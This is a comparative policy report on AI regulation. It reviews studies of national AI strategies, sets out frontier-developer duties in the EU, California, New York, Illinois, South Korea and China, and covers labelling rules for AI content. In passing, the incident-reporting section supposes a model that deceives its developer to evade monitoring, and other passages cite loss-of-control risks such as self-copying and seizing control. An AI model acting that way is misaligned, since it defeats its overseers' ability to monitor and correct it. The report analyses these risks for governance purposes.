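9. Publish the codebook, data and calculations. ENVIPOLCON's *Project Datasets*, from the project behind Holzinger's environmental figures, is a good model.

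## Studies that compare many policy documents

Four recent studies compare AI policy across countries using large numbers of official texts. Faveri and Bhasin read national strategies, while Schwab and colleagues coded individual provisions. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground between American and Chinese documents. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which words occur near each other in texts from the EU, the United States and China. Only Faveri and Bhasin followed texts over several years, so the other three studies can show how similar policies were but not whether they were becoming more similar.

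### What national strategies share

Faveri and Bhasin looked for AI strategies in 205 countries and territories and found that 95 countries had published one. They coded 74 documents, counting an updated strategy separately from the original. They first read the strategies to list their goals, approaches and principles, then reread every strategy and recorded whether each item was present.

Nearly all the strategies (71) support national AI research, and 68 call for ethical use of AI. Building national capacity is a goal in 61, and becoming an AI leader in 59. Only 23 include human rights as a goal, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", meaning ethical language with little substance.

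The figure of 23 somewhat overstates the gap because it counts only strategies coded as having human rights as a goal. The codebook also lists human rights as an ethical principle, so a strategy that mentions them only in its ethics chapter could be missing from the count. Still, human dignity and diversity, which the codebook lists as principles, each appear in fewer than 35 strategies. The coding also does not distinguish a single sentence about ethics from a funded programme with staff.

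Most governments' strategies supported research from the start, so the near-complete "convergence" on research that Faveri and Bhasin describe involved little change. Only three strategies in the whole set lack this support, so at least 23 of the 26 published by the end of 2019 must have had it. Explainability and reliability became more common after 2020, which is better evidence of change. But the charts show raw counts, and the number of strategies published in a year ranges from three to eighteen. Faveri and Bhasin decided against percentages because some years had so few strategies, but they could have grouped the years, since 35 strategies date from 2017 to 2020 and 39 from 2021 to 2025.

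Faveri and Bhasin also compared national strategies with those of three regions. African countries matched their regional strategy most closely, with only two national goals missing from the African Union's text. They suggest that governments with little capacity used the regional strategy as a template. That cannot explain all of the match, because Mauritius published its strategy in 2018, six years before the African Union adopted one. The regional drafters may have borrowed from national strategies instead. A long regional strategy is also likely to match more national goals than a short declaration, which may partly explain why the Nordic and Baltic countries scored lower.

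The language filter may also have excluded more strategies than Faveri and Bhasin report. They count 11, but in their appendix they mark 20 countries, six of them in Latin America, as having strategies in languages other than English.

### Mostly advice

Schwab and colleagues studied a narrower subject, rules on general-purpose AI, in more detail. They coded 382 provisions from 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, as they stood on 30 July 2026. The documents come from twenty jurisdictions, including Kenya, Peru, Japan and the EU, that host none of the developers of the most advanced models. The provisions cover assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

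Most jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas: sixteen according to the abstract, fifteen according to the conclusion. Taiwan may account for the difference, because the results table lists it as having rules on evaluation, while the text says it has none. Either number makes coverage look more complete than it is. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas, if EU law is counted for France and Germany, but only five have more than one in each.

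Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 per cent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of those and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions have none. Britain's twelve are all in two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime, and none puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

Evaluation is a good example of this pattern. Of its 136 provisions, 90 have organisations assess themselves, and only six are in binding law. The abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but the results section lists two laws that apply to developers, the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. It is safer to conclude that at most two of the twenty jurisdictions have such a requirement. Texts that name a test usually don't define what counts as passing.

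Governments also give quite different instructions about the same risk, such as loss of control, the danger that people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. Ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks its agencies about kill switches and limits on self-replication. India's guidelines call for a human to approve critical actions, and the EU's code of practice sets out when developers should not proceed. A count of topics would record loss of control in all four, but a developer who had satisfied one of them would still have work to do for the others.

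The share of binding provisions probably understates the pressure on firms in some countries. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that recipients of ministry guidance take it to mean "obey". A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. In Chile, chatbots on shopping sites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it. The researchers learned of these cases from experts, because the policy texts show only legal form. They conducted interviews for only three of the twenty jurisdictions and relied on written checks by experts for the rest.

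Schwab and colleagues built their four areas partly from EU, OECD and G7 texts, so the EU was always likely to score well, as they acknowledge. They also made one record for each section of a document, with few exceptions. A government that divides its guidance into many short sections will therefore seem to have more provisions, which can lower the share that is binding without any change in the law.

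The choice of documents matters even more. Faveri and Bhasin list South Africa among the countries with a strategy, but Schwab and colleagues found no documents there within their scope. Faveri and Bhasin cite Nigeria's 2024 strategy as an example of responsible data practice, while Schwab and colleagues' dataset has only one entry for Nigeria, a bill that the legislature has not passed.

### American and Chinese documents in 2024

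In April 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards and company papers. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English tagged 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two of them then independently rated the overlap between the countries and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
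|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; poor explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; technical measures such as watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

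Overlap was weak for only one of the eight risks, compared with five of the thirteen approaches. For example, documents from both countries treat it as a problem when users know too little about an AI system, but overlap is weak on requiring anyone to disclose information.

"Moderate" covers a wide range because it applies whenever the documents partly agree but also differ in important ways. Both countries, for instance, show concern about chemical weapons. In his 2023 executive order, President Biden asked how much AI adds to what a person could already do with the internet. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, tested models on hazardous chemicals in a benchmark category called "content security", which also covered gambling and pornography. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents would do well on the Chinese test, but an American evaluator would still want to know whether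 a determined user could get past the refusal and learn something useful.

The evidence for some ratings is thin. For outside audits, the American evidence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House, and the Chinese evidence is an Alibaba white paper and a draft law written by academics. No government imposed a duty through any of these documents. Siddiqui and colleagues report no formal measure of agreement between the two raters, so it is hard to know how many of the moderate ratings another pair of raters would have called weak.

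The American half of the comparison has also become dated. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of its 189 passages, and the most important was Biden's order, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The order's requirement that developers report very large training runs was the main American evidence for overlap on licensing or registration. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on hiring software, another of the sources, from its website later that month. NIST's risk framework is still available, although the Trump administration has told the agency to revise it. Siddiqui and colleagues state prominently that they finished their analysis before the order was revoked.

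US federal policy on registration moved away from China's, which did not change. California has since passed its own law on frontier models, but the study did not cover state laws.

### Which words stand near "safety"

Guo and Zhang make a stronger claim than the others. They argue that the EU, the United States and China regulate different things under the same names. They call this "structural incommensurability" and conclude that technical adjustments cannot bring the three systems into line.

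The evidence comes from a network of 50 terms for each jurisdiction, drawn from official texts of 2023 to 2025. A program moved a window of 15 tokens (words or fixed phrases) through the text, one token at a time. Two terms inside the same window counted as occurring together. The program then scored each pair on a scale where 0 means the terms occur together as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always occur together. Pairs with high enough scores became links in the network.

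Guo and Zhang used two main measures of a term's importance. Degree centrality is the share of the other 49 terms that the term is linked to. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with well-connected terms, so a term with only a few links can still score high.

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most links | "High risk" (18 of 49) | "Risk" (19 of 49) | *Anquan* (14 of 49) |
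| Highest eigenvector centrality | "Conformity assessment" | "Education" | "Generation/synthesis" |
| Closest to "safety" or *anquan* | "Health" (0.52) | "Robustness" (0.38) | "Stability" (0.24) |

Guo and Zhang conclude from these results that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as an engineering system to improve sector by sector, and China treats it as infrastructure whose output must not disturb social order.

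The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, which in English usually means protection from accidents, and security, which usually means protection from attack. It appears in the Chinese terms for food safety, cybersecurity and national security. A Chinese rule on AI *anquan* could therefore concern a faulty robot, a stolen model or a forbidden political opinion, and readers have to work out which from the context. Translators have used both "basic safety requirements" and "basic security requirements" for the title of one Chinese standard for generative AI.

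Guo and Zhang compare the neighbours of *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", with those of "safety" alone, although their American texts use "security" about as often as "safety" (25 and 26 times). Some of the difference between the countries may therefore come from the languages. Merging the two English words and rerunning the program would show how much, but they do not report doing so.

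### Does proximity show that the objects differ?

The American result is based on very little text. A term that appears once falls inside 15 successive windows, and "machine learning", with eight mentions, appears in 120. "Robustness" and "reliability", the two terms closest to "safety" in the American texts, appear in 15 windows each, which implies one mention of each. The EU texts mention "robustness" 31 times, and it shares 141 windows with "safety", compared with 14 in the American texts. It scores lower in the EU texts because it also appears in many other places, and the formula gives higher scores to rare words that happen to fall near the target.

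The 15-token window may also span far more than 15 words of the original text. The published scores imply about 2,000 windows for all the American texts, yet Biden's order, which Guo and Zhang list among them, alone has well over 15,000 words. The 49 terms in their appendix account for 1,934 mentions, close to the number of windows, so the program apparently dropped almost all words except these terms before it applied the window. If so, 15 tokens could cover a long paragraph, whereas Guo and Zhang wanted to capture a single clause.

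They call *anquan* a "super-node" that joins the technical and political parts of the Chinese network, but it has links to 14 other terms, the same number as "safety" has in the EU and American networks. Its betweenness score, which measures how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others, is 0.05. "Safety" has the same score in the American texts and about twice that in the EU texts. The Chinese terms for "algorithm" and "research and development" score more than five times as high as *anquan*.

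Stock phrases probably explain some of the other results. The AI Act repeatedly refers to "health, safety and fundamental rights", which would be enough to put "health" beside "safety". In the American network, "finance" has the third-highest eigenvector centrality with only six mentions, probably because it appears in lists. American documents often list the fields where AI can do harm, such as employment, education, finance and health, and every word in a list is a neighbour of the others.

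Better data would not settle the matter, because the words around a term show what a writer associates with it. If a company offers the same chatbot in Paris, Dallas and Shanghai, officials there may describe it in different words because one worries about discrimination and another about political content. Vocabulary also varies with the type of document. The AI Act is a statute and many American texts are guidance, so their wording would differ even if the two governments agreed. Guo and Zhang could have set a baseline by testing how far two American documents differ from each other, but they did not.

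Legal definitions are better evidence, and they support a weaker version of the claim. Schwab and colleagues collected 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or a type of it. Half describe a model, and only four clearly describe a complete system built on one. Eight refer only to "AI" or "technology". Singapore's framework applies to systems that generate content, so it covers a small image generator but not a highly capable model that doesn't generate content. South Korea's computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so some models will exceed the EU's threshold but not South Korea's.

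Governments sometimes use similar words to regulate different things. But a lawyer can list these differences, and a developer can find out which side of each threshold its model falls on. Two governments could also agree to change a threshold, and Guo and Zhang have not shown that such adjustments would fail. China and Europe both adopted the international standard on AI management, which suggests that they can work from a common text for at least some purposes.

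### Where the studies clash and where they agree

The computational studies disagree most sharply. Silva rated Chinese and EU documents as very similar, while Guo and Zhang found that the two governments were regulating different things. Both results could be accurate about the wording, because Silva measured how much the documents resemble each other overall, and Guo and Zhang measured how terms cluster within them.

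Guo and Zhang also disagree with Siddiqui and colleagues about reliability, which looks like an American concern in the word networks. Siddiqui and colleagues rated overlap on reliability as strong, after finding that NIST and China's industry ministry describe it in similar terms and that a Chinese standard requires tests for it. Their finding deserves more weight because it comes from passages readers can look up.

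Faveri and Bhasin found that national strategies regularly include privacy among their ethical principles, while Siddiqui and colleagues found weak overlap on privacy between the United States and China. The weak overlap may be due more to the choice of documents than to differences between the countries. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for documents specifically about AI, so they left out China's main privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law.

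Despite these differences, all four studies found that governments' stated aims are more alike than their requirements. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because some gap between aims and requirements would appear in almost any field. Similarity tends to drop under a stricter test, as Holzinger's environmental figures showed.

None of the four studies measured duties at two dates, so they cannot show whether that gap is closing. Schwab and colleagues suggest repeating their survey after twelve months, in the summer of 2027. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria all had bills before their legislatures that would require providers to assess or evaluate their systems. If several of these bills pass with those duties intact, a second survey could find convergence in binding law. The Chilean experts the researchers consulted did not expect their country's bill to pass in its present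 form.

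## Legal comparison of duties on frontier developers

A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice sends the European Commission a confidential report on the risks of each of its most capable models. California requires the same company to publish its policy for assessing those risks. China has no equivalent duty for developers and focuses its rules on the content that AI services provide to the public.

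The table compares the main duties in six jurisdictions. The thresholds are measured in the total number of operations used to train a model. The Illinois column follows the text the state Senate passed.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ | Developers of models above 10²⁶; most duties need revenue above $500 million | As California | As California | Operators of systems at or above 10²⁶ that meet other conditions | Providers of generative AI services to the public |
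| Risk assessment | Required | As the developer's framework provides | As California | As California | Required | Required for services that can sway public opinion |
| Published framework | At most a summary (Code) | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | No | No |
| Testing | Required, including adversarial tests | As the framework provides | As California | As California | No test specified | Mostly of content |
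| Outside audit | No, but the Code often requires outside evaluators | No | No | Every year | No | No |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days (Code) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None fixed | 4 hours for serious cybersecurity incidents at most firms |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Suspension; fines under other laws, up to 10 million yuan |
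| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General and a state office | Attorney General and the emergency agency | Science ministry | Internet regulator and other departments |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages to January 2028 | January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year | August 2023 |

### The EU's two tiers

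The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. In the first tier, every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

The second tier is for models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model below that threshold in this tier, for example because it has a very large number of users.

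Article 55 gives second-tier providers four further duties. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and they must assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model against theft and tampering.

The article is short, so most of the detail is in the Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 participants helped develop the Code, which came out on 10 July 2025, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept and must hold a model back if its risk exceeds that level. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is no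 riskier than one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified.

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with four deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A company that refuses to sign still has the four duties in Article 55, but must persuade the Commission that it meets them in some other way.

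### One template in three American states

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

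A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its security and the risks of using the model inside the company. The law does not define an acceptable level of risk or prescribe a test. The Attorney General can therefore sue a company for violating its framework, but not for adopting a weak one, provided it covers all ten subjects.

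Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework. They must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its languages and intended uses. But the section on civil penalties applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that ignores these duties does not face a fine under it. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The act originally applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The original version also barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable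 risk of critical harm.

The amendment repealed that text and replaced most of it with California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now contains the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same ten subjects and the same $500 million revenue test. New York moved closer to California partly by dropping its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to adopt the same core template. The states' laws share the figures of 50 people, $1 billion and $500 million, which confirms that the template was copied.

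The states still differ in what they add to the template. New York's framework must explain "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's must explain how the developer "approaches" it. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have enough facts to reasonably believe it happened. To develop or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement about its owners and contacts and pay a share of the oversight office's costs.

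Illinois adds an annual outside audit, which no other state requires, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California considered annual audits in a draft of SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They would have started in 2030, which would have given a very young auditing industry time to grow. Illinois allows less time, as audits and frameworks become compulsory in January 2028 under the Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

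The Illinois auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted versions of its published documents. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and disclosure duties and assesses its internal controls, but does not test the model. A developer with a lax framework could pass, much as a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can pass under criteria it wrote itself.

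Supporters think it is sensible to let developers write their own rules for now. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing a particular test into a statute, but a less convincing reason to deny officials the power to reject an inadequate framework, since they could use that power without fixing the tests in law.

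### What counts as an incident

If thieves copy a model's parameters but nobody has yet been harmed, the developer has five days to report the theft under the EU's Code. In California, New York and Illinois, it has no duty to report unless the theft leads to death, injury or one of the listed catastrophes.

Suppose a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and the danger of a catastrophe rises materially. All three states require the developer to report this even if it stops the model in time. The EU's list of serious incidents has no equivalent entry, so the developer might have nothing to report to the EU until the deception led to a breach or to harm.

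A developer could therefore have reporting duties in both the EU and the states and never report the same event to both. Either could also learn about a dangerous model from an incident that the other never hears of.

### South Korea's narrower duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires companies with very large AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. As written, these duties resemble those in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

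A government decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but a system must also use the most advanced technology and be able to significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, officials said no existing model met all the conditions.

If a company breaches Article 32, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem, and can fine it up to 30 million won only if it ignores the order. Article 30, which Schwab and colleagues listed among the few binding rules on evaluation, is weaker still. It only requires companies offering "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in health care, to make an effort to get safety certification beforehand.

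### What China regulates instead

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures that seven departments issued in 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. A company with a small public chatbot therefore has to follow all of the Measures, but a laboratory that trained the most powerful model in the country and used it only for its own research would have no duties under them.

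Many of the duties are about content. For example, a provider must prevent its service from inciting subversion or promoting terrorism. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model, perhaps by retraining, and report the matter to the authorities. Services that can sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, brought AI into national law for the first time, as the University of Turku notes. Its new article on AI mostly describes what the state will do, including supporting research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk assessment. It does not require frontier developers to test their models.

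A guideline that ten departments issued in April 2026 is closer to a check on dangerous systems. It requires AI organisations to set up ethics committees, and the University of Turku reports that government departments organise expert reviews of high-risk work. This work includes systems that can influence public opinion or people's emotions, and systems that make autonomous decisions where safety is critical. The guideline identifies these systems by what they do, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen might not qualify.

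Chinese officials do discuss catastrophic risks in guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 first published in September 2024 and revised a year later, warns that AI could help extremists learn to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The first version advised developers to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of their training data. It also warned that an AI system might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. The second version made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

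This list of dangers is close to the ones in the EU's Code and SB 53, but the framework is voluntary and has no penalties. It does not require developers to disclose the results of their tests for loss of control. The government could change that without passing a new law by adding tests for dangerous capabilities to the registration of public services.

### Two models under six sets of rules

A hypothetical company with annual revenue of $20 billion has trained two models, one using 3×10²⁵ operations and the other 2×10²⁶. It offers both worldwide in early 2028, by which time all the state duties should apply unless Congress has overridden them.

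The smaller model was trained with three times the computation of the EU's threshold but less than a third of California's. In the EU, the company must notify the Commission, test the model, assess its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents. In California, New York and Illinois, the company has no frontier duties for this model. South Korea's Article 32 does not apply to it either. The larger model makes the company a large frontier developer, but the framework the company publishes has to cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

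The larger model is over every threshold. The company's duties in the EU are the same as for the smaller model. In all three states it must also publish a framework that covers the model, disclose summaries of its risk assessments when it releases the model, and send officials regular summaries of the risks from using it internally. It has 15 days to report an incident to California and 72 hours to report it to New York or Illinois, and it must pay for an audit in Illinois. If the model meets the decree's other conditions, the company must also send its risk assessment to the South Korean ministry.

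China's rules do not distinguish between the two models. A public chatbot built on either would have the same duties.

The company's size affects the American result much more than the European one. If its revenue were $300 million, it would not need a framework or an audit in any of the three states, even for the larger model. The EU has no revenue test for its second tier.

Further training can also change the result. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so if the company spent another 8×10²⁵ operations on the smaller model, the total would reach 1.1×10²⁶ and the state's duties would apply. If a different company downloaded the larger model and trained it further with 7×10²⁵ operations, only the EU would be likely to treat that company as a new developer. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for modified models at a third of the original computing power,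 which here is about 6.7×10²⁵ operations. California's definition requires a developer to have used more than 10²⁶ operations itself.

Training compute is a rough guide to danger because a newer, more efficient model may be more capable than an older one that took more operations to train. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and the Commission can amend the EU's threshold too. The two thresholds could move closer together or further apart without a new law.

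The potential fines differ even more than the thresholds. The EU could fine this company up to $600 million, while a South Korean fine would be about as much as the company earns in 30 seconds. New York would need to prove about 200 repeat violations to reach the EU's maximum.

### Are the states moving towards the EU?

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the three state laws look intentionally coordinated. California required transparency, New York added faster incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois added audits. The commentary concludes that together they move American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act.

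The commentary compares the EU and American systems to product safety law. Such a law defines the product and who is responsible for it, requires a check against safety requirements before sale, and makes companies report accidents to an authority that can punish them. The commentary finds all of these elements in the AI Act and in a federal bill based on the state laws. It considers the American bill more demanding because the bill requires an outside assessment where the EU lets a manufacturer declare that its own product complies.

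This comparison uses the wrong part of the AI Act. Manufacturers' declarations belong to the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed, and the commentary concedes that general-purpose models do not fit the framework of product regulation. The check before sale comes from the federal bill. None of the three states requires outside approval before a company releases a model.

The state laws are much closer to the EU's Code of Practice. Both require large developers to have a safety framework, and both cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The similarity may come from frameworks that major developers had already adopted voluntarily. The legislatures of California and New York both acknowledged those frameworks in their laws, and the Code's drafters may have started from them.

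SB 3444, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, provides more direct evidence of European influence. A developer with a suitable safety protocol could meet one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Illinois would be accepting European rules without the EU accepting anything in return.

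The states have not moved towards the EU on the power to stop a release. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. New York can penalise a company that operates a model without filing its disclosure statement, but it dropped its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases.

### Federal law in December 2026

Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. The main dispute is over preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and required the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. The order also threatened some states' federal funding.

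An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 still took effect three weeks after the order. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with rolling back or narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI models.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. The 269-page draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Days earlier, Trump had signed an order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner,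 and Trahan cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as a reason for joining.

The draft would set national rules much like those of the three states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification organisations among the draft's provisions. On 23 July, the draft's sponsors introduced a separate bill developed from the same work, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the Act's duties, which include independent audits, would depend on the developer's size.

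Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were considering a legal duty for companies to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. Under the bill, the government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

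The states have prepared for a federal law. California and New York can let developers follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state rule if the federal one is equivalent or stricter. The Illinois text allows a federal rule to replace the whole Act, but only if that rule also requires independent audits. These clauses would reduce duplication but would not protect the state laws from preemption. If Congress overrode those laws and put nothing similar in their place, the United States would move away from the EU on almost every duty in the table.

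### Which duties have converged

The three states have converged in substance on published frameworks. All three have matching definitions, impose binding duties, and can fine large developers. Because New York changed its text, this is also a rare case with evidence from two dates. The states have not converged on audits, which only Illinois requires.

EU and US state rules are most alike in the risks they require large developers to address. A company that has tested its larger model for loss-of-control risks and for its ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks can use much of that work under both sets of rules. The European Commission can reject a company's conclusion that the risk is acceptable, but a state attorney general mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework.

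Incident reporting rules have partly converged. The EU and all three states require developers to report incidents, and large developers face penalties if they do not. But the events they must report differ enough that a regulator in one jurisdiction cannot assume it would hear about an incident reported in another.

Outside checks in the EU and Illinois differ despite their similar vocabulary. An outside evaluator under the EU's Code examines the model, while an auditor in Illinois examines the company's compliance, so a developer could not use one report in place of the other.

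South Korea's duty to assess risks is worded similarly to the EU's, but it covers far fewer models and carries almost no financial penalty. China shares the concern about loss of control and catastrophic misuse but addresses it in voluntary guidance. The word "framework" also has a different meaning in each jurisdiction. In California it is a document that a company publishes and must follow, in the EU it is a document that a company sends mainly to the regulator, and in China it is the government's advice to industry.

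## Legal comparison of labels on AI content and registration of services

China, the European Union and California all now require companies to put a hidden mark on the pictures their AI systems generate. Only China also requires a company to register its chatbot with the government before the public can use it. The University of Turku considers labelling a particularly clear case of convergence between Chinese, European and American state rules. The rules on launching a service have hardly converged, although both sets of rules often apply to the same companies.

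### China's labelling rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other departments issued labelling measures in March 2025, which took effect that September. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) reproduces an English translation. The measures require visible labels, which tell people that AI made what they are seeing or hearing, and hidden marks for software, which generators must write into the file's metadata (the descriptive data stored with a picture or recording).

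The detailed labelling rules are in China's mandatory national standard GB 45438, which Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates in full. The label on a picture must say that AI generated or synthesised it, and must be at an edge or corner in letters whose height is at least 5 per cent of the length of the picture's shortest side. An audio clip can carry a spoken notice or a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI". The hidden mark must be in a field whose name includes "AIGC" (AI-generated content) and must give the generating company's name or code and a unique number for the item.

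Platforms must check the metadata of what people post. They must label the content as AI-generated if a hidden mark in the metadata confirms it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, and as suspected AI-generated if there are other traces of AI. Users must declare AI content when they post it. They can ask the company that runs a generator for a copy without the visible label, but the company must then keep a record for at least six months. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

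The government kept the technical demands modest. The standard leaves watermarks, which hide a signal in the picture itself, optional. In an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026), Yu Yonghe, who runs the regulator's technology bureau, explains that watermarks are more robust than metadata but too complex for many small websites. Yu adds that platforms do not have to run software that detects unmarked AI content.

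### Article 50 and its code of practice

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides duties between the provider of an AI system and the "deployer", the business or public body that uses it. Providers must mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin (2026).

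Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A deepfake can show an invented person or place. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the test is whether a reasonable viewer might think the subject could exist, so an invented street counts but a dragon does not. Artists and satirists can disclose a deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work. China's measures have no such allowance.

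A voluntary code of practice, separate from the one for general-purpose models, fills in the details. According to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026), providers who sign it generally apply two marks, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and give the public a free way to check for them. Freshfields says that plain text needs only a watermark, because it cannot carry metadata, and that passages under 200 tokens need no mark. Companies that do not sign must persuade national authorities that their own methods are adequate, and the European Commission notes that each authority will judge this separately.

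### California's law and its influence on Europe

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and has amended it twice. The act covers images, video and audio but not text. Generators must add a hidden mark giving the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. The mark must be extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible.

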